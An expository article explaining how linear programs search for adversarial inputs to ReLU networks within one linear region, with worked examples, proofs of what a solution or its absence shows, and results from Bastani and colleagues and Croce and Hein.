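# Linear programming search for adversarial inputs to ReLU networks, and its relation to reachability analysis

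## ReLU networks, adversarial inputs and linear programs

An adversarial input lies very close to an input that a neural network classifies correctly, yet the network gives it a different label. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed searching for such inputs by linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, wrote that finding adversarial inputs "can be thought of as a special case of reachability", the question of whether a network maps any input from one given set into another. They also wrote that the 2016 encoding "cannot be applied to reachability". These statements are compatible because the first is about a problem and the second is about one method of solving it. To explain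 the difference precisely, we need to specify what a network computes, which inputs count as adversarial and what a linear program can express.

### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. It then applies one simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number by zero. Writing z₀ = x for the input, hidden layer i computes

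sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and zᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ).

The last layer usually consists of the affine map alone. In a classifier, its output has one entry, called a *score*, for each possible label, and the network assigns x the label with the highest score. This description also covers the convolutional layers common in image networks, because they are affine maps.

A network small enough to work through by hand has a single input x, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B:

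- h₁ = ReLU(x + 3)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
- score A = h₁ − 1
- score B = 7·h₂

For x = 0 the ReLUs output 3 and 0, the scores are 2 and 0, and the label is A. For x = 2 the ReLUs output 5 and 1, the scores are 4 and 7, and the label is B.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

The ReLU is the only nonlinear operation in such a network. It is *active* when it passes its input on and *inactive* when it outputs zero. The *activation pattern* of an input specifies whether each ReLU in the network is active or inactive.

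Suppose that the activation pattern stays fixed. An active ReLU then multiplies its input by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0, and both operations are linear. For a whole layer this amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one, so that zᵢ = Dᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, and Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, both use this device. A network with two hidden layers becomes

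N(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives N(x) = Ax + c, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

(The matrix A is unrelated to the small network labelled A.) More layers only make the products longer. A composition of affine maps is always affine, so the whole network reduces to a single affine map, whatever its depth.

The formula holds only for inputs that produce the pattern. An active ReLU requires its input s to be at least zero, and an inactive one requires s to be at most zero. In the first layer, s is always an affine function of x, and in later layers it is affine because the modes of all earlier ReLUs are fixed. Each ReLU therefore contributes one linear inequality on x, and the inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form the *linear region* of the pattern. Any set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is convex,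 meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

The small network has three linear regions. The last column of the table gives the difference m between score A and score B.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Score A | Score B | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −3 | inactive | inactive | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active | inactive | x + 2 | 0 | x + 2 |
| x ≥ 1 | active | active | x + 2 | 7x − 7 | 9 − 6x |

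Two ReLUs can have up to four activation patterns, but only three occur here, because an inactive h₁ with an active h₂ would require both x ≤ −3 and x ≥ 1. The pieces of m join continuously because the neighbouring formulas both give −1 at x = −3 and both give 3 at x = 1.

With more than one hidden layer, each layer adds its own inequalities. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, all without biases. The ReLUs of the first layer receive x, y and −y. Suppose the first two ReLUs of each layer are active and the third is inactive. The first layer then requires x and y to be positive, and it outputs x, y and 0. The ReLUs of the second layer receive −x + y, y and 0, which adds the requirement that y exceed x. The network's output is the first of the three resulting values minus the second plus the third, so on the wedge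 where 0 < x < y it equals (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x. Only seven of the 64 conceivable activation patterns occur in this network.

Papers differ on how to classify a ReLU whose input is exactly zero. Stargalla and colleagues count it as inactive, so every input has exactly one pattern and the regions do not overlap. Gokavarapu lets it count as either active or inactive, so neighbouring regions share a border where the input of some ReLU is zero. The two affine maps agree on that border because the ReLU outputs zero in either mode. Linear programming requires the second convention because its constraints use ≤ and ≥, not strict inequalities. The table above also follows the second convention.

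Stargalla and colleagues identified six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some are based on the activation pattern, as here, while others are based only on the function the network computes and may merge neighbouring regions that have the same affine map. Their example network with six ReLUs has seven regions by activation pattern (two of them too thin to have any interior), but only three if all inputs with the same affine function are grouped together. The pattern-based definition is the useful one for linear programming because the pattern supplies the inequalities that describe the region.

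### Adversarial inputs

The definition of an adversarial input starts from a *reference input* x*, which the network classifies correctly, and a radius ε. It also needs a measure of distance. Bastani and colleagues use the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single entry:

‖x − x*‖∞ = max over j of |xⱼ − x*ⱼ|.

For an image, a radius of ε allows every pixel to change at once, each by at most ε. An input x is adversarial if it is within distance ε of x* and the network gives it a different label from that of x*.

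Bastani and colleagues want perturbations so small that they would not affect how a human classifies the image, and in their experiments they set the radius ε to 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The definition assumes that a human would classify the perturbed image the same way, but does not check this in each case. Much smaller changes can be enough to alter a network's label. In one of their examples, a network for small colour photographs labels an image "automobile", then labels it "truck" after changes of at most 3 units per pixel.

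A *targeted* search looks for an input within the radius that receives one wrong label chosen in advance, while an *untargeted* search accepts any wrong label. An untargeted search can be run as a series of targeted ones, one for each wrong label, keeping the nearest adversarial input found. For a network that recognises ten digits, this takes nine targeted searches.

The *margin* is the score of the reference input's label minus the score of the target label. In a network with two labels, an input within the radius is adversarial exactly when its margin is zero or less. With more labels, a targeted search must also require the target to score at least as high as every remaining label, which adds one linear inequality for each. An input whose margin is zero or less can fail this stricter test because a third label scores higher than the target. It is still adversarial in the untargeted sense,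 because the correct label no longer has the strictly highest score.

Ties count as adversarial under this definition. The formulation of Bastani and colleagues gives an input a label whenever no other label scores higher, so two labels apply at a tie. A deployed classifier would have to break the tie and might still return the correct label. But counting ties guarantees that a nearest adversarial input exists whenever there are any at all. If the definition required a margin strictly below zero, there would often be no nearest one, because one could always move a little closer to the border.

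In the small network, let the reference input be x* = 0. Its label is A and its margin is m = 2. In the middle region the margin x + 2 falls to zero at x = −2, and it remains negative for all smaller inputs. On the other side, 9 − 6x reaches zero at x = 1.5 and keeps falling. The inputs that can count as adversarial are therefore x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 1.5, and the radius decides which of them do:

- for ε = 1 there are none;
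- for ε = 1.5 there is exactly one, the tie at x = 1.5;
- for ε = 2 there are the point −2 and the whole interval from 1.5 to 2.

### Linear programs

A *linear program* is the problem of finding real numbers that minimise a linear function, the objective, while satisfying a finite list of linear equalities and inequalities. For example, one might minimise v₁ + v₂ subject to v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 and v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 4. The minimum is 2, reached at v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 2. A choice of numbers that satisfies every constraint is *feasible*. If no such choice exists, the program is *infeasible*, as this one would be with the additional constraint v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1. The objective can also decrease without limit, but not when it is a distance, because distances are never negative. To find out only whether a feasible choice exists, one can set the objective to the constant 0 and accept any feasible point, as Lomuscio and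 Maganti do in their basic encoding.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this bound is "weakly" polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of bits in the coefficients as well as on the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes the dependence on the bits. Kalai (2026) discusses it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, together with a second OpenAI result. This second result rules out polynomial running time for the textbook simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible set. Practical solvers differ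 from the textbook method in many ways, and Huiberts considers the result's practical relevance limited. For the search for adversarial inputs, Khachiyan's theorem already guarantees that a single linear program remains manageable as the network grows.

A linear program, however, cannot express a choice between sets of constraints. All of its constraints must hold together, so its feasible set is always convex. A ReLU with input s and output z involves such a choice, since either s ≤ 0 and z = 0, or s ≥ 0 and z = s. In the small network, the inputs −2 and 1.5 are both adversarial for ε = 2, but their midpoint, −0.25, has a margin of 1.75 and keeps the label A. The adversarial inputs therefore do not form a convex set, and no linear program has exactly these inputs as its feasible points, even with auxiliary variables. Within a single linear region, the activation pattern fixes which case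 applies to each ReLU and the margin is an affine function of the input, so a linear program can require the margin to be zero or less. Between −3 and 1, this constraint is x + 2 ≤ 0.

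## The search around one input as a linear program

Bastani and colleagues write down constraints that exactly determine the distance from the reference input to the nearest adversarial input. These constraints are intractable in general, so the researchers shrink the set of allowed solutions until a linear program can describe it.

### Pointwise robustness

A network is ε-robust at x* if every input within distance ε of x* receives the same label as x*. A network that fails this test at one radius also fails it at every larger radius, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. The *pointwise robustness* ρ marks where failure begins:

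ρ(x*) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : the network is not ε-robust at x*}.

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, which need not belong to the set. In the small network of the previous section, with x* = 0, the nearest adversarial input is the tie at x = 1.5, so ρ = 1.5. If the classifier broke the tie in favour of the correct label, the network would fail at every radius above 1.5 but not at 1.5 itself, and the infimum would still be 1.5. If no input receives a different label, the network fails at no radius and ρ is infinite by convention.

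The value of ρ depends only on the network and the reference input. The radius ε is a threshold applied afterwards. With ties counted, an adversarial input exists within distance ε exactly when ρ(x*) ≤ ε. Bastani and colleagues estimate ρ for every image in a test set and use these estimates to calculate how often a network has an adversarial input within ε, and how close the adversarial inputs are in those cases.

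For a targeted search, let ρₚ(x*) be the distance from x* to the nearest input with label p. Then ρ(x*) is the smallest ρₚ(x*) over all wrong labels p.

### The exact constraint system

To compute ρₚ, Bastani and colleagues translate the statement "the network gives x the label p" into constraints. They introduce variables for the values inside the network as well as for the input. In the notation of the previous section, for a network with k hidden layers, these are the vectors sᵢ and zᵢ before and after the ReLUs of layer i, and the vector y of scores. Three groups of constraints connect them:

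- **Affine layers.** sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every hidden layer, with z₀ = x, and y = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁ for the scores.
- **ReLUs.** For every ReLU, with input s and output z, *either* s ≤ 0 and z = 0, *or* s ≥ 0 and z = s.
- **Output.** yₚ ≥ yᵣ for every other label r.

The network gives x the label p if and only if some choice of the remaining variables satisfies all of these constraints. Once x is fixed, the first equality determines s₁. Each either-or constraint then determines the corresponding entry of z₁, even when s is zero, where both alternatives give z = 0. The same happens in every later layer, so the variables must take the values that the network computes, and only the output inequalities can fail.

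In the search for an adversarial input, x is a variable too. ρₚ(x*) is the smallest ε for which the whole system, together with the condition ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, has a solution. For the small network with target label B, the system consists of

- s₁ = x + 3 and s₂ = x − 1;
- either s₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, or s₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = s₁;
- either s₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0, or s₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = s₂;
- 7·h₂ ≥ h₁ − 1.

### Why the either-or constraints are the obstacle

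The feasible set of a linear program is convex because it is the intersection of the convex sets defined by each linear constraint. Joining constraints with "or" gives a union instead, which need not be convex. Bastani and colleagues give the example "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0". The points (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (−1, −1) does not.

Even a single ReLU has this problem. The pairs (s, z) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy its constraint, since the ReLU maps −2 to 0 and 2 to 2. Their midpoint, (0, 1), violates it, because the ReLU maps 0 to 0. The allowed pairs form a line with a bend at the origin, and a segment joining points on opposite sides of the bend leaves the line.

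One could remove the "or" by treating every combination of alternatives as a separate system with only linear constraints. But a network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ combinations, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 ReLUs. On their conference poster, Bastani and colleagues attribute the NP-hardness of the exact formulation to these disjunctions.

### Convex restriction

Bastani and colleagues choose one combination instead of trying them all. Replacing "C₂ or C₃" with either C₂ or C₃ alone can only remove solutions, because anything that satisfies one of them also satisfies "C₂ or C₃". After one such replacement for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain and the feasible set is convex. They call the result a *convex restriction* and contrast it with the more familiar convex relaxation, which enlarges the feasible set to a convex one. Every solution of the restricted system also solves the exact system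 and is therefore a real input with the target label. However, the distance found this way can be larger than the true ρₚ.

The reference input determines the choice. One runs the network on x* and records the input s of every ReLU. The restricted system then contains, for each ReLU,

- s ≥ 0 and z = s if the ReLU is active at x*;
- s ≤ 0 and z = 0 if it is inactive at x*.

These inequalities describe the linear region of x*. If x* lies on a border between regions, the ReLU that switches there can be treated as either active or inactive, and Bastani and colleagues treat it as inactive. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, point out that such borders have measure zero and make no difference in practice.

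Any other combination of alternatives would also produce a linear program, but its region might be empty, like that of the fourth activation pattern in the small network. The region of x* always contains at least x*. Bastani and colleagues give another reason for searching this region. Earlier research had attributed adversarial inputs to the linear behaviour of networks, so they expected to find such inputs where the network is exactly linear. A reviewer of their paper questioned this inference, because a network may be almost linear over a much larger area than the region where it is exactly linear.

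In both the preprint and the conference version, Bastani and colleagues mistakenly swap the two equalities in the formula for this step, so that an inactive ReLU has z = s and an active one has z = 0. A second reviewer had already remarked that the conditions looked switched. The general rule stated just before the formula, to keep whichever alternative x* satisfies, gives the correct version above. In the small network with x* = 0, the printed formula would set h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x − 1, and the condition for label B would become 7(x − 1) ≥ −1. The nearest solution would then be x = 6/7, where the real network scores about 2.86 for A and 0 for B, so the supposed adversarial input keeps its label.

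### The linear program with a variable for every neuron

The L∞ distance is not a linear function of x, because it involves absolute values and a maximum. A standard device removes both. One adds a variable t and requires that no entry of x differ from the corresponding entry of x* by more than t. The smallest t that meets this requirement is the distance. Minimising t therefore finds the nearest solution directly, and there is no need to try one radius after another. The complete program for target label p is:

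minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ xⱼ − x*ⱼ ≤ t for every entry j of the input;
- sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every hidden layer i, with z₀ = x;
- sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ for every ReLU that is active at x*;
- sᵢⱼ ≤ 0 and zᵢⱼ = 0 for every ReLU that is inactive at x*;
- y = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁;
- yₚ ≥ yᵣ for every label r other than p.

The weights, the biases, x* and the activation pattern are known numbers, so every line of the program is linear in the variables x, t, s, z and y. If the program is feasible, its minimum is Bastani and colleagues' estimate ρ̂ₚ(x*), and the x that attains it is an input with label p at that distance from x*.

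The problem remains a linear program when more linear constraints are added. For example, keeping pixel values within their range adds the constraint 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 255 for every pixel. Croce and Hein allow any set of inputs described by finitely many linear inequalities. They also consider other measures of distance. For the L₁ distance, the sum of the absolute changes, the search in one region is still a linear program. For the Euclidean distance, it becomes a convex quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and is still tractable.

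Image pixels are whole numbers, but the solution of a linear program can contain fractions. If the target label only ties with the correct label, rounding the solution can easily stop it from being adversarial. When Bastani and colleagues generated adversarial images for further training, they therefore strengthened the output constraints to yₚ ≥ yᵣ + α, with α = 3, so that the target label wins by a clear margin. The input found under this stronger condition is usually farther from the original.

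### The linear program in x and t only

The variables inside the network are a convenience. Once the activation pattern is fixed, all of them are affine functions of x, and one can substitute them away. Write sᵢ = Vᵢx + vᵢ. For the first layer, V₁ = W₁ and v₁ = b₁. For every later layer, with Dᵢ again the diagonal matrix of the activation pattern,

Vᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁DᵢVᵢ and vᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁Dᵢvᵢ + bᵢ₊₁.

The last step of this recursion gives the affine map Ax + c of the whole network. With Aₚ for row p of A and cₚ for entry p of c, the program becomes:

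minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ xⱼ − x*ⱼ ≤ t for every entry j of the input;
- (Vᵢx + vᵢ)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every ReLU that is active at x*, and ≤ 0 for every ReLU that is inactive at x*;
- (Aₚ − Aᵣ)x + cₚ − cᵣ ≥ 0 for every label r other than p.

Croce and Hein formulate their search this way, with one inequality per hidden neuron to describe the region. Their output condition is weaker, because the target label has to score at least as high as the correct label of x*, but not every other label. For a single target, the weaker condition can therefore lead to a nearer input on which a third label scores highest. Both conditions give the same minimum distance over all targets. If any wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one at x, then the highest-scoring wrong label scores at least as high as every other label there, so x also satisfies the stricter condition with that label as the target.

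Both versions have the same solutions for x and t but differ in size. One network in Croce and Hein's experiments classifies handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and has 65 ReLUs in two hidden layers. Without bounds on the pixel values, the sizes for this network are as follows.

| | A variable for every neuron | x and t only |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 925 | 785 |
| Equalities | 140 | 0 |
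| Inequalities | 1,642 | 1,642 |

The shorter version can take more memory than the longer one. In a convolutional network each neuron receives only a few values from the layer before, so most coefficients in the longer version are zero and need no storage. Multiplying the layers together destroys this sparsity, since a neuron deep in the network can depend on every pixel. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, applied the search to networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 entries, the matrices Vᵢ of a network that size would contain about 8.6 billion numbers. They avoided storing these matrices by using a solver that needs only their products with vectors, which one can compute by passing the vectors through the network.

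### The small network solved

For the small network, with x* = 0 and target label B, the ReLU h₁ is active at the reference input and h₂ is inactive. The program with a variable for every neuron, after substitution of s₁ and s₂, is:

minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ x ≤ t;
- x + 3 ≥ 0 and h₁ = x + 3;
- x − 1 ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0;
- h₁ − 1 − 7·h₂ ≤ 0.

The last line requires the margin to be zero or less. Substituting for h₁ and h₂ turns this into x + 2 ≤ 0, which leaves a program in x and t only: minimise t subject to −t ≤ x ≤ t, −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≤ −2. The feasible inputs run from −3 to −2, and the one nearest zero is x = −2, so the minimum is t = 2.

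Running the network on x = −2 confirms the answer. The ReLUs output 1 and 0, and both scores are 0, a tie, which counts as adversarial. With a required gap of α = 0.5, the condition would be x + 2 ≤ −0.5 and the solution would move to x = −2.5, where B has the higher score, 0 against −0.5. The estimate ρ̂ = 2 is larger than the true value ρ = 1.5 because the nearest adversarial input lies beyond x = 1, in a region that the program excludes.

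### Max-pooling and other layers

Many image networks contain *max-pooling* layers, which divide the incoming values into small groups and pass on only the largest value of each group. The exact constraint for a group of four values u₁, …, u₄ with output z is an either-or constraint with four alternatives, one for each value that could be the largest. Bastani and colleagues treat it like a ReLU and keep the alternative that holds at x*. If u₂ is the largest value there, the program contains

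z = u₂, u₂ ≥ u₁, u₂ ≥ u₃ and u₂ ≥ u₄.

A ReLU takes the maximum of two values, s and the constant 0, so max-pooling can be treated in the same way. In a network with max-pooling, the affine map is therefore valid only on a region where the position of every maximum and the mode of every ReLU are fixed. Croce and colleagues write these inequalities in terms of x alone. They also note that average pooling, skip connections (which carry values past one or more layers) and batch normalisation in a trained network are affine. Such layers change the matrices in the program but add no inequalities.

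### One target label instead of all

Bastani and colleagues solve one linear program rather than a separate one for every wrong label. They target the label with the second-highest score at x*, citing simplicity and efficiency. This label has the smallest margin at x*, so it needs the smallest change in the scores to become the predicted label.

The smallest change in the scores does not always require the smallest change in the input. Suppose that the margin for some target is m at x* and has the slopes g₁, …, gₙ with respect to the n entries of the input. If every entry may change by at most t, the margin can fall by at most t·(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Leaving aside the inequalities of the region and the other labels, the nearest input with margin zero is then at distance

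m / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

If the runner-up label has a margin of 2 and slopes whose absolute values add up to 1, its distance is 2. A third label with a margin of 3 and slopes whose absolute values add up to 3 is closer, at distance 1. Targeting only the runner-up can therefore increase the estimate of ρ, in addition to the effect of the convex restriction. Any adversarial input found this way is still valid, because an input with any wrong label is adversarial.

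In their comparison with exact solutions, Croce and Hein used all nine wrong labels. In later work on larger networks, Croce and colleagues ranked the labels by score at x* and used several of the top-ranked ones to find starting points for the search.

### Adding inequalities only when a solution violates them

Even a single linear program can be slow to solve, because it contains an inequality for every ReLU in the network. Bastani and colleagues reduce the work by leaving most of them out at first. A survey with its own implementations of such methods, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), calls the procedure "iterative LP" and abbreviates it to ILP. (The same abbreviation usually stands for integer linear programming, which is something else.) In the survey's implementation it runs as follows:

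1. Run the network on x* and record the activation pattern.
2. Set up the program with the equalities z = s and z = 0 that follow from the pattern, the output constraints and the distance objective, but without the inequalities s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0.
3. Solve the program. If it is infeasible, stop without an adversarial input.
4. Run the network on the solution. If the activation pattern is still that of x*, return the solution.
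5. Otherwise, add the missing inequality for a ReLU whose mode has changed, and go back to step 3.

Bastani and colleagues add all the violated inequalities in each round, while the survey's implementation adds one at a time. Both variants give the same minimum as the full program. Leaving out constraints can only enlarge the feasible set, so if the reduced program is infeasible, so is the full one. It also means that the reduced program's minimum is never higher than the full program's. If the reduced program's solution also satisfies the constraints left out, it is feasible in the full program, and no other feasible point can be nearer. The loop must end because each round adds at least one inequality and there is only one per ReLU.

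In the small network, the loop ends after one round because the program without the inequalities x + 3 ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≤ 0 still has the solution x = −2, which satisfies both. If score A is h₁ + 1 instead of h₁ − 1, the loop needs a second round. The margin in the middle region is then x + 4, and the first round returns x = −4, which violates x + 3 ≥ 0. The real network has h₁ = 0 at this point, with a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the label has not changed. The second round adds x + 3 ≥ 0, which contradicts x + 4 ≤ 0. This makes the program infeasible, so the loop stops with the correct result that the region contains no adversarial input.

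Stopping after the first round would mean relying on the affine map outside the region where it is valid, which can fail in large networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports an experiment with 54 linear programs, 18 for each of the image classifiers ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Each program used the affine map at one image. In all 54 cases, the solution lay outside the image's linear region and the network did not change its label. These programs cannot have enforced all the inequalities of the region, since a solution that satisfies them cannot lie outside it. In the iterative procedure, such a solution fails the check in step 4 and leads to another round.

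The iterative procedure is faster because many of the inequalities are redundant. In Bastani and colleagues' example, a network with eight hidden ReLUs, only two of the eight inequalities bound the region around the chosen point, and the other six hold wherever those two do. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits, the iterative procedure took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with more than two minutes for the full program. Bastani and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude, although these two timings imply a factor of at least 80. On a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, one image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor.

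## What the linear program covers and what its answers prove

The linear program is exact within the linear region of the reference input, but it gives no information about inputs outside that region. How much an answer proves therefore depends on how far the region extends and on whether the program can represent the network and the question.

### Coverage

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
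| Network | ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling, affine layers | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, attention layers |
| Distance | L∞, L₁ | Euclidean (L₂), number of changed entries (L₀) |
| Limits on the input | any polyhedral set | whole-number pixels, either-or limits |
| Labels | one target per program | all wrong labels at once |
| Inputs | the linear region of x* | every input beyond it |

A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative input by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of replacing it with zero. The only change to the program is that the equality z = 0 for an inactive unit becomes z = 0.01·s. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* explains that a network with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and GELU, computes a smooth function instead of a piecewise affine one, so it has no linear regions to search. One can still compute the affine map that matches the network's value and slopes at x*, but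 this map generally agrees with the network only at x*, so the network may not assign the target label to a solution found with it. For their experiments, Bastani and colleagues replaced the sigmoids of the original LeNet with ReLUs. One reviewer objected that the paper's title and abstract suggested a method for any neural network.

The linear program doesn't need to include a softmax at the end of a classifier, because the softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The attention layers of a transformer, however, apply a softmax in the middle of the network and multiply computed values by one another, and neither operation is piecewise linear.

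*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) names L₂ and L₀ as the distances that most of the literature uses. The L₂ (Euclidean) distance turns the linear program into a quadratic one. The L₀ distance, which counts how many entries of the input have changed, is harder to accommodate. If two images each differ from x* in one pixel, but not the same one, both are at L₀ distance 1 from x*, while their midpoint differs from x* in both pixels and is at distance 2. The images within L₀ distance 1 of x* therefore do not form a convex set, so no linear program can describe them.

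The input constraints can describe any polyhedral set, meaning a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. They can keep pixels in their range, freeze part of an image, or hold its average brightness constant. A rule that allows changes in one corner or another, but not both, requires two programs, one for each corner. The target condition, that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, is also an either-or condition, so each wrong label needs its own program.

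The last row of the table is the most restrictive. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), several studies found that if a network is expressive enough, each training input typically lies in a different linear region. When that happens, a search around one image covers no part of the region containing another.

### What a solution proves

Suppose the program for target label p returns an input x at distance t from x*. This input satisfies the inequalities of the linear region, so the program's affine map gives it the same scores as the real network does. The program requires p to score at least as high as every other label, so p does in the real network too. The input is therefore adversarial for every radius ε ≥ t. This argument makes no assumption about where adversarial inputs usually lie.

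The distance t is the smallest one within the region, but there may be a nearer adversarial input elsewhere. The true distance ρₚ is a minimum over all inputs with label p, whereas the estimate ρ̂ₚ is a minimum over only those that lie in the region. A minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, and ρ is the smallest of the ρₚ, so

ρ̂ₚ ≥ ρₚ ≥ ρ.

If the program has no solution, the inequalities still hold with ρ̂ₚ set to infinity. The first inequality is an equality exactly when the region contains one of the nearest inputs with label p.

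This one-sided error affects the two statistics that Bastani and colleagues use to describe a whole network. The *adversarial frequency* is the share of reference inputs with ρ ≤ ε. Overestimating ρ can only remove inputs from this count, so the measured frequency is at most the true one. The *adversarial severity* is the average of ρ over the inputs counted in the frequency, and a small value means that adversarial inputs are very close. The measured severity can be too high or too low. For example, if two images have true distances 5 and 15 and ε is 20, the true severity is 10. If the program returns 10 and 15, the measured severity is 12.5. If it returns 5 and 25, the second image drops out of the average and the measured severity is 5.

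### What the absence of a solution proves

If the program has no solution within distance ε of x*, then no input in the region within that distance has the target label. This proves that the network is ε-robust at x* only if the region contains every input within ε of x* and the programs for all other wrong labels also have no solution within that distance. Checking only the runner-up label is therefore not enough.

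It is easy to check whether the ball fits. Inside the region, the input s of every ReLU is an affine function of x, so the distance formula for the margin in the previous section applies to it as well. If s has the value s* at the reference input and the slopes g₁, …, gₙ, its sign can switch only from distance

|s*| / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

onwards. The smallest of these values over all ReLUs, r, is the distance from x* to the border of its region. The ball lies in the region as long as ε ≤ r.

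Now let ρ̂ be the smallest result over all wrong labels. Any adversarial input is either in the region, at distance ρ̂ or more, or outside it, at distance r or more. This gives a bound from both sides:

min(r, ρ̂) ≤ ρ ≤ ρ̂.

If ρ̂ ≤ r, the two ends coincide and the program has found the exact distance. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves a closely related theorem. It replaces ρ̂ with the distance at which the affine map would change its label if the region's inequalities were ignored. Both distances in that theorem have closed formulas, so the test needs no solver.

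In the small network with x* = 0, the ReLU h₁ switches at distance 3 and h₂ at distance 1, so r = 1. The program returns ρ̂ = 2. These values show only that ρ lies between 1 and 2. Its actual value is 1.5. The answers at different radii are as follows.

| ε | Program | Real network | Status of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infeasible | no adversarial input | proved |
| 1.25 | infeasible | no adversarial input | correct but not proved |
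| 1.75 | infeasible | x = 1.5 is adversarial | adversarial input missed |
| 2 | returns x = −2 | x = −2 is adversarial | proved |

The program gives the same answer for ε = 1.25 and ε = 1.75, although the correct answers differ. Only a search of further regions can distinguish the two cases.

Limits on the input can make an inconclusive program conclusive, because only the permitted part of the ball has to lie in the region. If the small network could receive only inputs up to x = 1, every permitted input within distance 3 of x* would be in the region, and the answer 2 would be exact.

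### How often the answer is exact

For ordinarily trained networks, the condition for an exact answer almost never holds. Croce and colleagues checked it on the test sets of three image collections, using the Euclidean distance. They also trained networks with an added penalty for training images close to the border of their linear region or to a change of label. The table gives the share of test images for which their theorem yields the exact distance.

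| Images and network | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clothing, 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The penalty did not always reduce accuracy. Test error fell from 12.27% to 11.15% for a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, but rose from 9.61% to 10.22% for clothing. Even with the penalty, the method reached almost no definite answers for convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images.

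Exact distances, where available, show how far other searches fall short. For one traffic-sign network trained with the penalty, Croce and colleagues had the exact distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. They compared these distances with the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a widely used gradient-based search. For 2,330 images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% larger. The attack took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 for the region-based method.

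A region can contain adversarial inputs even when the share of exact answers is low. The border distance r depends on the direction in which the region is narrowest, while a solution only requires the region to extend far enough in one direction. Croce and Hein observed that searching a region typically finds an adversarial input for at least one wrong label, though that input is not necessarily close to the original.

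### The experiments of 2016

Bastani and colleagues tested the program on two convolutional networks, LeNet for MNIST and the 23-layer network-in-network (NiN) for CIFAR-10. They set the radius to 20 pixel units for both.

On LeNet, the linear program took about as long per image as an older search by Szegedy and colleagues, with both methods targeting the runner-up label. The older search uses the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS-B to minimise a weighted sum of the network's loss for the target label and the size of the perturbation. It tries different weights to find a small perturbation that works.

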